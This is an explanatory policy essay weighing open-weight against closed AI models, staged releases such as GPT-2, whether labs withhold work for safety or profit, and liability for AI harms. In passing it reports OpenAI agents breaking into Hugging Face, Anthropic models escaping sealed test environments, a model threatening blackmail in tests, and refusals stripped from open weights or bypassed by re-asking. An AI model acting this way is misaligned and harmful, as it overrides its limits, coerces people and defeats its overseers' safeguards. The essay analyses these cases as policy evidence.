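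The signatories argue that outsiders can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards, while closed models may "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". They compare open weights to open-source software, which supports most of the internet. The comparison is imperfect, because nobody can spot a mistake by reading a model's billions of numbers as a programmer can by reading source code. Still, researchers with the weights can do experiments that a hosted service doesn't allow. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, says some of its safety research needs the weights. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser to the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

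Open weights also make AI available to people who couldn't train a model themselves. A hospital can adapt an open model to its own records without sending them to another company, and the developer can't later change or withdraw the hospital's copy. Open models can also cost much less to run. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a long hacking test cost roughly $85 with either of two Anthropic models, an estimated $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with a DeepSeek model, though the DeepSeek model didn't get as far.

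The signatories' political argument is that closed models leave an important technology in the hands of a few providers. Mark Zuckerberg made a similar point that summer in the *Wall Street Journal*, although Meta had by then begun to keep its best models closed. Amodei replied that AI tends to concentrate power in any case, because better models need more computing. He says in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) that open weights merely shift power to whoever has the most chips. This is a good answer to those who want to compete with the frontier labs, but a weaker one to a small firm that only wants to summarise its invoices without depending on one of those labs.

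Surveyed researchers share some of the concerns on each side. In the University College London survey, O'Donovan and colleagues found that 3.9% of respondents named the concentration of power as their main worry about AI, while 10.6% named malicious use. The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues showed that respect for open science doesn't rule out review before publication.

Open weights helped Hugging Face investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents in July. Its staff wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. They first tried leading hosted models, but the safeguards blocked requests containing real attack commands. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which also kept stolen passwords from leaving the company, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually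 take days.

Hugging Face makes money partly by hosting open models, but it said its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". A lab could also solve the problem by approving defenders in advance, as OpenAI does through a programme for vetted security teams, though this would help only those who had applied before they needed access.

### The case for restriction

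Since a developer can't recall released weights or monitor their use, one of the few safeguards left is to train the model beforehand to refuse harmful requests. Anyone with the weights can often undo that training cheaply. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, puts the cost of stripping the safeguards from Z.ai's latest model at a few thousand dollars of computing. AISI's testers got past DeepSeek's model's occasional refusals of a hacking task without undoing its training, by asking again.

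The July letter concedes that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace. But its signatories say that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability.

Amodei disputed that in a statement Anthropic published three days after the letter. He agreed that open weights widen access and help competition, and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". But he doubted that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worried particularly about biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while a defence would take years.

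He also wrote that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition but wouldn't stop criminals. He wanted mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also wanted tighter limits on selling chips to China and action against industrial-scale distillation, which means training one model on another's answers without permission. The letter's signatories defend distillation as a normal technique but accept targeted legal measures against its abuse, so the two sides are closer on this than they seem in the wider debate.

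For the most capable open models, testing may differ little from a ban. Suppose a model is safe only while it refuses to help with weapons. It will pass if the regulator tests it as supplied, but fail if the regulator assumes that users will remove the refusals. The developer may then have no way to fix the problem except by withholding the weights. Amodei mentions research that might make open models safer by training them in separable parts. If it succeeds, developers could perhaps leave out a dangerous ability instead of relying on refusals.

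OpenAI has both supported openness and warned about it. It signed the July letter and has its own open model, but Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that both labs were warning policymakers about powerful open weights. In August Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote in *The Defender's Window* that OpenAI had been giving its hacking capabilities only to trusted defenders. He complained that other companies had since released open models only a few months behind, and warned that the next ones would speed up the threat.

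People on both sides of the dispute have commercial interests in it, so their motives can't settle it. OpenAI and Anthropic earn most of their money from closed models and lose customers to free competitors. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has warned of regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep out smaller ones. Brockman's post also recommends several OpenAI products. On the other side, Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, Microsoft rents out computing, and several signatories use Chinese models in their own businesses, according to *AISN #78*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety.

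The letter's claim that a closed model can still go badly wrong is correct. OpenAI's closed models broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic found that several of its own had got into three organisations' systems from supposedly sealed test environments. But both companies could at least stop their models once they knew what had happened.

### What a release adds

The marginal risk of releasing an open model is the harm expected with the release minus the harm expected without it, when people would still have existing tools. For example, a criminal who uses an open model to write a fraudulent email might otherwise have used a hosted model or written the email himself, so the fraud may not add to the marginal risk.

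In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to assess marginal risk, the risk that releasing a model openly would add. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) sets out the method in six steps. An assessor identifies who might do what harm, how much of that harm already occurs, and how well existing defences cope with it. The assessor then gives evidence of what the release would add, considers how hard the addition would be to defend against, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues applied this method to subjects such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found that the research was too thin to measure the marginal risk.

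The evidence on hacking is now much better. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI (2026), tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, shortly before its weights were released. One test was a simulated attack on a weakly defended company network. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2, which anyone could already download, completed 11 steps, Kimi K3 completed 17, and the leading American closed models completed 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack once. In 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in a web browser's software, Kimi K3 never took full control of a target, while the leading models did so in about 20.

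Kimi K3 was far behind existing models in these results, but CAISI had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, which ordinary customers can't do. Marginal risk depends on how much Kimi K3 adds to what a criminal could already get from closed models with their safeguards on and from other models he can download. Its release added more risk than the comparison with the frontier suggests if those safeguards work well, and less if criminals can easily get round them.

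Comparing each model only with the one before can also miss the total increase in capability. On ExploitBench, a test built around browser flaws, GLM-5.2 scored 24%, Kimi K3 32% and GLM-5.3 54%. An assessor could have approved Kimi K3 because it was only a little better than GLM-5.2, then judged GLM-5.3 against Kimi K3, and never asked whether the whole rise from 24% to 54% was acceptable. Comparing every release with a baseline from a fixed earlier date would avoid this, but it would also blame the latest developer for dangers that others had already created.

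In April, Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. Five months later, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American lab reported that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete attacks about as well. The committee also describes break-ins at South Korean banks soon afterwards, in which the attacker reportedly used an open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This shows that criminals use open models, but not how much the model helped, because the attacker might have managed with other tools.

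### Who gains from disclosure

A release can help defenders as well as attackers, and marginal risk depends on which of them gains more. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that this varies between fields, depending partly on whether an adequate defence is possible and whether attackers would have made the same discovery themselves. They warn that AI researchers have borrowed ideas from computer security, where publishing a flaw often favours defenders because programmers can fix it, and that researchers cannot assume the same for AI.

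Much depends on how quickly a fix is installed. In an invented example, a researcher finds a flaw in code that runs in a million web browsers and a million hospital drug pumps. She publishes the details with a fix, and criminals need ten days to turn her paper into a working attack.

The browsers update themselves, and every two days half of those still exposed install the fix. After ten days one in 32, or about 31,000, is still exposed. Hospitals have to take each pump out of use and have an engineer update it, so repairing half of them takes two years. After ten days about 990,000 pumps are still exposed.

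If she had kept quiet, nobody would have repaired anything, but criminals might have found the flaw themselves. If the probability of that is *q*, an average of *q* × 1,000,000 machines of each kind would have been exposed. Publishing therefore protects browsers if *q* is more than about 3%, but protects pumps only if *q* is more than about 99%. Between those two values, publishing makes people who browse the web safer but puts patients at greater risk.

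She could do better by telling the pump's manufacturer privately and publishing once most hospitals had made the repair. Security researchers often do this, and it works because a specific party can fix the flaw. No manufacturer can issue a repair that stops a father from believing a cloned voice is his daughter's. People can learn to call back, and banks can stop accepting a voice as proof of identity, but these changes may take longer than repairing the pumps.

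Amodei's worry is about viruses, and that field resembles the pumps. Hacking lies somewhere in between, and AI may be changing the balance between attackers and defenders. When Brockman asked one of OpenAI's models to examine his personal website, it found 13 weaknesses in about 15 minutes and fixed them within an hour or so. He thinks AI may eventually give defenders a lasting advantage, while the Center for AI Safety thinks the balance generally favours attackers. A simple personal website is easy to repair, so Brockman's experience is weak evidence that AI could do the same for a hospital that runs old software and can't switch it off.

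The value of *q* also matters when a lab decides whether to release weights. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's model performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap for open models was six to ten months. If someone else will release similar weights in half a year, a lab can't keep them from attackers by withholding its own, but it can give defenders half a year to prepare. That time would help a lot with securing browsers and much less with securing pumps.

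### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI tried to gain time in this way in 2019. In February it announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. It had trained four versions, ranging from 124 million to about 1.5 billion parameters, and at first released only the smallest. Its staff feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. They planned to study each version before releasing the next. They released the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million version in August and the largest in November.

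*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), written by OpenAI's staff and outside partners, describes what they did in those nine months. OpenAI gave four research institutions early access, mostly to study misuse, bias and ways to detect machine-written text. It also published samples of the models' writing so that others could build detectors, and watched online forums where people organised disinformation and harassment.

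Many researchers objected, including Anima Anandkumar, a machine learning professor at the California Institute of Technology, who accused OpenAI of spreading fear and preventing other scientists from reproducing its work. Her complaint was in Merton's spirit, since nobody outside OpenAI could check the model's abilities or the supposed danger. Some of the project's own findings support the critics. Solaiman and colleagues found people discussing misuse but almost no sign that they could carry it out. They attributed the discussion to press coverage of the announcement, so OpenAI's warning had itself drawn attention to misuse.

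OpenAI's decision to withhold the largest version of GPT-2 didn't stop others from building similar models. Students at Brown University built and published one, partly to show that it was possible. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, also reproduced GPT-2 and meant to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. OpenAI concluded that withholding the model no longer offered much protection, because motivated people could make their own.

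The lack of visible misuse is only weak evidence that GPT-2 was harmless. OpenAI's staff monitored public forums and admitted that they would probably not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing. But they had released two versions larger than the first before they released the last, so they had some evidence from public use. They were wrong, or at least early, about the danger, and the delay held up other researchers for a few months. If they had instead released a model that really was dangerous, they could not have undone it.

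*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later suggested improving the method by having a neutral board choose who gets early access, so that testers needn't fear losing access if they report something embarrassing. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that in 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, but somebody leaked the weights after 12 days.

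Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 was much shorter than the nine months OpenAI had taken to release a model that wrote passable paragraphs. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that on 14 August 2026 Z.ai said the model was so good at exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. Two weeks may be enough to find a serious fault, but a hospital needs longer than that to replace its software.

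### US policy on open-weight models

As of early December 2026, the United States has no general ban on open-weight models, including Chinese ones. Its voluntary system for testing advanced models before release excludes American open models.

President Trump signed an order in June that lets the government examine certain models up to 30 days before their release. On 4 August the White House showed AI companies its framework for these reviews. According to Xinhua, the government asks American companies to submit closed models with some of the most advanced hacking abilities. Open models are exempt at first but may face review if they become much more capable. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) adds that the White House had no plans to publish the framework, so outsiders can't easily tell where the limits are.

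The exemption for open models is odd on safety grounds, because testing before release matters most when nobody can correct a mistake afterwards. It makes more sense as industrial policy. The House Homeland Security Committee found that American companies were adopting Chinese open models because they were cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best, and that the United States had no competitive alternative. Extra requirements for American open models could make it harder to produce one. The exemption also does little harm while American open models lag well behind the best models, but officials would have to notice when they catch up.

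Congress has been more concerned with where a model comes from. In September it was considering a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reports that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese developer on its trade blacklist over distillation, although Z.ai was already on the list. The House report of 20 November recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Its 12 recommendations, which are not law, also include an American open-weight initiative, according to Smalley (2026) in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*.

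Barring Chinese models from government work might reduce the risk of hidden faults or dependence on a rival state. It wouldn't stop criminals from downloading the weights, and Amodei made the same objection to banning American businesses from using the models. Software companies are still lobbying to keep open models available. The Business Software Alliance said these models lower costs across many industries, in an appeal reported on 2 December in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026). American users could also lose access to Chinese models without any action by Washington. According to the House report, some Chinese developers now require large commercial users to negotiate separate licences, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

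## Whether labs withhold work for safety or for commercial advantage

A lab that withholds a model or a paper can nearly always give a safety reason, and it usually has a commercial reason too. Except in certain situations, both motives lead to the same decision, so we can't tell from the decision which one the lab acted on.

| What the lab has | A lab moved by safety | A lab moved by commerce |
|---|---|---|
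| A dangerous ability that customers would pay for | Withholds it or limits who can use it | Sells it |
| Harmless information that rivals could use | Publishes it | Keeps it secret |
| A safety finding that embarrasses the lab | Publishes it | Keeps it secret |
| A model without dangerous abilities | May open it whether it is ahead or behind | Opens it when behind, closes it when ahead |

These are extreme cases, and every real lab has both motives. Even a purely commercial lab would hold back a product that might cause a disaster and ruin the company.

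The table leaves out work that is both dangerous and easy for rivals to copy, because both labs would withhold it. That category is large for anyone who thinks rapid progress in AI is dangerous, as many people at frontier labs do. For them, a paper on training models more cheaply is a hazard, and keeping it secret is a safety measure that also protects profits. Secrecy about training methods is therefore weak evidence of either motive. Better evidence is whether a lab withholds information that couldn't help anyone build a stronger model, such as a comparison in which its own model did badly.

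### What companies leave out

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues) scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they tell the public, from the sources of their training data to how they enforce their rules for users. The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each.

The average in 2024 was 58, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the questions and left only nine unchanged. They also added four companies, all of which scored in the bottom half, and fewer companies filled in their own reports, which tends to lower a score. Still, seven of the nine companies that appeared in both editions scored lower the second time, and some stopped giving information they had given before. OpenAI, for example, named Microsoft as the supplier of its computing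 power in 2024 but named no supplier in 2025, although this information posed little danger.

Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing and how people use their models. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data, and that companies see computing as a competitive advantage. Anthropic answered 27 of the 100 questions by saying it kept the information private "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". Google wrote that exact computing figures could both reveal its approach to competitors and help "bad actors" reconstruct it.

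Eight of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and Google, described how they protect their models' weights from theft. Security would be a more convincing reason for secrecy if companies were most secretive about subjects like this, where security matters most.

The questions about danger are better for telling the two motives apart, and there most of the industry acted as a commercial lab would. Twelve companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. Wan and colleagues point out that good test scores help sell a model, while a list of its risks may help someone sue.

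Commercial interests seem to determine what Anthropic and OpenAI publish about their methods, while concern for safety has some influence on what they publish about risks. Neither earned more than three of the 34 points for explaining how it built its model, but both earned 60% of the points on risks and 80% of those on measures to reduce them. Google earned 20% on risks and 40% on measures to reduce them, while Meta earned 20% on risks and nothing on measures. Anthropic also sells trust to businesses, so its candour about risk may partly be marketing.

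Commercial interests can encourage disclosure in other ways. IBM uses its openness as a selling point with business customers who worry about models trained on pirated data. It also has less to lose from disclosure than a frontier lab, since it said one of its models cost about $10 million in total.

The index also shows that companies that release open models are not always transparent. Of the five developers with open flagship models, IBM and AI21 Labs scored well, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta finished in the bottom half. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), Meta released Llama 4 without a technical report, and Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. A lab motivated by safety would have been more likely to publish the report and withhold the weights, because weights are much riskier to share.

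### DeepMind's publication rules

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Its sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). An extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) describes a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and says that researchers often had to persuade several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher couldn't imagine DeepMind releasing "the transformer papers" now, after OpenAI had built ChatGPT on Google's design.

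DeepMind's embargo fits a commercial motive better than a safety one. DeepMind applied it to strategic papers, which are not necessarily dangerous. A fixed six-month delay also makes more sense for protecting a lead over rivals, who will have moved on by then, than for preventing harm. A delay meant to allow time to repair a flaw would depend on how long the repair took.

Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that former researchers also said DeepMind had held back work in which Google's models performed worse than others. It is hard to think of a safety reason for that. They said DeepMind had held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models too. The motive there is less clear, because a company might do this to give a rival time to fix a flaw or to avoid a public quarrel.

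According to a summary on the personal blog joshuaberkowitz.us, DeepMind defended the changes by saying they told researchers early on what they could publish, which avoided wasted effort. It added that it still published hundreds of papers a year. Both claims may be true, but a lab that publishes hundreds of papers can still withhold the few that matter most.

The accounts come from unnamed people, some of them former employees, who may have grievances. If the accounts are right, the case is awkward for Amodei, because Hassabis is his main example of another scientist in charge. Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins and has been used by more than two million researchers. According to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*, the *Financial Times* reported in July 2026 that Google had reassigned most of the original AlphaFold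 authors within the past year.

Other companies had also become more secretive. *Publish or profit* (Hemmadi, 2024) quotes Richard Socher, who runs the AI company You.com, saying that before ChatGPT "everyone was publishing, in all the major labs, all the time". Socher thought ChatGPT had shown that there was more money in selling models than in writing papers about them. The timing is only weak evidence for his view, because ChatGPT also persuaded many people that AI might soon be dangerous. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, gave both business and safety as reasons for keeping some data and improvements private. Nicolas Chapados, who leads research at the software company ServiceNow, was more direct about why it published less on technology it was building into products: "We want to maintain our ability to operate as an AI vendor."

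### Meta's open and closed models

Meta has changed its position on open models more publicly than any other frontier lab. It launched its open-weight Llama models in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT. In a July 2024 essay quoted by the blog Intelligibberish, Mark Zuckerberg called open-source AI "the world's best shot" at spreading the technology's benefits. He explained that selling access to models wasn't Meta's business, so giving Llama away did not undercut its revenue.

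Meta then spent billions on a new AI group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. In April 2026 the group released its first model, Muse Spark, and kept it closed, as reported in Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026). Zuckerberg said the Muse family would include open models later, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

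In early August Meta launched an improved model, Muse Spark 1.2, with closed weights. *Meta Reopens Its Models* (Patience, 2026) notes that five days later the company promised to open them. It also released Muse Glimmer, a small open model that runs on a laptop, and an essay in which Zuckerberg repeated his case against leaving powerful AI to a few companies and argued that America needed the best open models in the world. Meta released the Muse Spark 1.2 weights on 15 October under the name Muse Spark Open. Three days earlier it had introduced a stronger model, Muse Wonder. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta kept Muse Wonder closed and that Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer, cited security and performance.

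Some of what Meta did fits the safety motive. *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) reports that Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training and said the model met the company's own limits on risk. According to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026), Meta had promised the weights within a few weeks but took more than nine, and some of the delay may have gone into that safety work. Meta also announced an independent board to oversee model releases. A cautious lab would also keep its strongest model closed, because that model is likely to be the most dangerous.

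But the model can't have become much safer in the five days between its closed launch and the promise to open it. Meta may already have been planning to open it, in which case the closed launch had little to do with danger either. Meta was also behind its competitors. In November 2026 the independent tester Artificial Analysis gave Muse Wonder 44 points on its Intelligence Index, compared with 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Nolan (2026), in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*, thinks the company may have been trying to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and to reassure investors. Patience sees the open models as a way for Meta to get its AI onto hardware it doesn't control.

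On the whole, Meta's record fits a commercial motive better than a safety one. Meta gave models away when other companies had better ones, closed its new model after an expensive attempt to catch up, and opened that model once it had a stronger one to keep to itself. Wang may still be right that Muse Wonder is too risky to open. If Meta later has the best model and opens it after it passes the same tests, that would be good evidence that Meta kept Muse Wonder closed for safety.

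### Safety research that stays inside

The two motives should lead to the most different decisions about safety research, but nobody outside a lab can count its unpublished papers. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in July 2025 that much of the company's safety work was unpublished. A former policy researcher there found it increasingly hard to get approval to publish, especially for a paper that raised a problem without offering a solution, but a former member of the team working on the control of superhuman AI said the team had mostly been free to publish. Researchers at Anthropic have described similar freedom, but also said that teams weigh a paper's usefulness against the work of writing it up.

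Labs probably leave a lot of work unpublished because a paper takes weeks to write and many results are too minor to justify the time. Some safety research is also dangerous to share, such as a reliable way to get past a model's safeguards.

A lab may also keep safety research private because it is commercially valuable. Sandhaus and colleagues (2025) studied why self-driving car companies were reluctant to share crash data and found that some treated safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. This could easily happen in AI, because the same work can make a model both safer and more useful. For example, training models on human feedback began partly as a way to get them to do what people want, but it also made chatbots good enough to sell to hundreds of millions of people.

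When the details of a safety method are too dangerous to publish, labs could still share them with each other through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded nonprofit whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A lab that withholds details only to keep them from criminals should be willing to do that, but a lab protecting its lead would be as reluctant to tell rivals as to tell the public. The Forum's full agreement on sharing information isn't public, so outsiders can't tell how much its members share.

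Labs publish some findings that embarrass them. Anthropic got a good deal of hostile press for reporting that its model had threatened blackmail in tests, which a rival could have avoided by keeping quiet about similar behaviour. OpenAI let outside investigators publish a report that made its agents' attack on Hugging Face look worse. These cases are weak evidence for the safety motive. Hugging Face had already gone to the police, so OpenAI couldn't have kept the attack secret for long, and critics such as LeCun have seen a commercial motive in Anthropic's warnings.

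### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic did not put its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, on general sale. It said the model was much better at hacking than earlier ones, and gave it only to selected organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. It called the programme Project Glasswing.

A sceptic could say that calling a model "too dangerous to sell" is good advertising. In the case of Mythos Preview, public evidence shows that the danger was real, though Anthropic may have overstated part of it. In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, reviewed that evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was less sure how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice. AISI has also said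 that Mythos Preview was the first model to beat its small simulated company network.

Restricting Mythos Preview could also have helped Anthropic commercially. Organisations in the programme might become customers, and rivals without access couldn't use the model for distillation. Anthropic would have had these reasons to restrict the model even if it had been harmless.

Anthropic's next step fits the safety motive better. On 9 June it put a model of the same class on general sale, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). They would do little to stop a rival from copying the answers to all the other requests. Anthropic was selling most of the model's capabilities and restricting certain uses, as a lab worried about those uses would.

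The restriction lasted only about two months, so it probably cost Anthropic much less than keeping the whole class of model off the market for a year would have. But two months of sales is still a real sacrifice for a company growing that fast. The delay also gave defenders some time, since an open model took about five months to match Mythos Preview at building complete attacks. Of the cases here, this is the best evidence that concern for safety can change what a frontier lab sells.

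### Results from models that nobody else can use

A lab can also publish what a model has discovered while keeping the model private. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with results found by an internal Claude model. Lattice cryptography protects data with hard problems about grids of points in many dimensions, and governments are adopting it because it should resist quantum computers. The Record reported in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) that one paper describes a new attack and the other three support the security of some kinds of lattice systems.

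The safety case for keeping the attack secret is weaker than it first appears. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of outside cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack doesn't break the two main US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. It solves certain related problems much faster than expected, but only with a quantum computer. The panel expects people to improve the attack, but advised organisations to keep switching to the new systems. The US standards agency, NIST, said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards.

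Given those findings, publishing was the safer choice. A weakness is far cheaper to fix while people are still installing the system, and other cryptographers can now look for the improvements that the panel expects. The panel also published its assessment by the end of November, so its members had almost certainly seen the results before the public did. A careful lab would get this kind of outside check before publishing.

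Publishing the papers also helped Anthropic commercially. It had applied to sell shares to the public five weeks earlier, and the papers showed investors what its unreleased model could do. They gave away nothing that Anthropic sells, because the proofs don't reveal how to train the model that found them. The case would distinguish the safety motive from the commercial one only if the panel had found that the attack broke systems in use, and Anthropic then had to choose between impressing investors and keeping quiet about the attack.

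OpenAI's mathematics papers are harder still to interpret. On 6 October 2026 it posted 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released, which solved or made progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 45% of the manuscripts came with code that lets a computer check the proof, as the Xena Project noted in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

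Merton would have approved of the proofs, which anyone may use and many people can check. He would have been less happy that mathematicians can't repeat the experiment or give the model a problem of their own. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems, which means the model made progress on roughly 9% of them. Outsiders can't rerun the model on the rest to see how it fails.

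Publishing the theorems while withholding the model is consistent with both motives, so the manuscripts alone are not evidence for either. The theorems can't help a criminal and don't show a rival how to build the model, so a lab with either motive would publish them and gain the publicity. A lab concerned about safety might withhold the model because it could be dangerous, and a lab seeking commercial advantage might withhold it because it was a valuable research tool or not yet ready to sell.

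### What would separate the motives

The lattice papers, the mathematics manuscripts and Meta's decision to keep Muse Wonder closed are all consistent with either motive, safety or commercial advantage. More examples like these wouldn't help much in distinguishing the two. An investigator would need to know what each lab decided not to publish or release, and what reasons its staff gave at the time.

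A lab could show whether it withholds work for safety or for commercial advantage by keeping a simple log of every proposal to publish a paper or release a model. Each entry would record the date, who decided, what evidence of danger they had, and what would have to change before they would reconsider. The lab would have to write each entry at the time of the decision, because it is easy to think of a safety reason afterwards. It would also have to log the proposals it approved, because refusals alone wouldn't show whether it had let equally dangerous work through when that was good for business.

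An investigator could then look at results that couldn't harm anyone. Suppose a lab's models beat a rival's in 20 harmless tests and lost in 20 others. If the lab published 18 of the wins and six of the losses, safety couldn't explain the difference. The former DeepMind researchers described this kind of pattern, and such a log would show whether they were right.

The dates would also help readers judge why a lab released a model soon after a rival released a similar one. Labs often do this, and it looks like commercial panic, but the rival's release also lowers the marginal risk. If a lab wrote in March that it would release its model once the safeguards passed a test, then released it in May because a rival had launched, it would need to explain the change. It would have a much better case if it had written in March that a rival's launch would change its assessment of the risk, and why.

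## Who should pay when an AI system causes harm

When an AI model causes harm, the victim bears the loss unless the law moves it to someone else. Courts and legislatures can move it to the developer through negligence, product liability or strict liability, or they can protect the developer from suit and leave the loss with the victim. The choice also matters before an accident, because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them.

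### Four rules

A victim who sues for negligence has to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. The American judge Learned Hand gave a rough test of reasonable care in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Under his test, an owner is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented, which is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability.

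The best argument for negligence is that a lab pays only if it failed to take sensible precautions. American courts also know the rule well, so Congress wouldn't have to invent one. In September 2026 senators were considering a version of it for AI, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Under this "duty of care", the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The weakness of negligence is that victims seldom know what a lab did or failed to do, and juries have to decide what was reasonable in a field whose methods change every few months.

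Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product. If a cracked bottle injures someone, American courts hold the manufacturer liable however careful it was. If the design is defective, courts in most states ask whether a safer design was available at a reasonable cost, which brings the rule close to negligence. But the victim doesn't have to find out which engineer made the mistake, which helps when many people or companies have worked on a model.

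Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed this rule in September 2025 in the AI LEAD Act, which would class AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, Hawley asks why parents can sue over a defective toy car but not a defective AI. The bill covers bad design, missing warnings, broken express promises and unreasonably dangerous defects, and lets states go further, according to the law firm Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. A year later, Hawley was still arguing that developers should face product-liability standards, Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*.

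Strict liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, gives the example of someone who keeps a tiger. In many places the owner must pay if the tiger hurts anyone, even if the cage was good. A lab knows far more about its model than any court does, and strict liability gives it a reason to use that knowledge. It will take a precaution that is worth the money even if no victim's lawyer would have thought to ask about it. Strict liability can also be defended as fair. The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) favours it because it would move the risk from society to the companies that hope for vast revenues.

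The case for protecting AI developers from lawsuits is strongest when a professional stands between the model and the person harmed. A doctor who uses an AI summary is trained to check it and knows the patient, while the developer knows neither the doctor nor the patient. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced a bill along these lines in 2025. According to NBC News, her office argued that outdated rules exposed developers to "unbounded legal risk" and discouraged innovation. The bill would have left licensed professionals responsible for their advice and given developers no immunity for recklessness or wilful misconduct. It didn't cover self-driving vehicles.

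That bill is the clearest recent version of the position, and it is narrow. In the autumn 2026 debates, the main alternative to new regulation was more liability, and the White House supported lawsuits.

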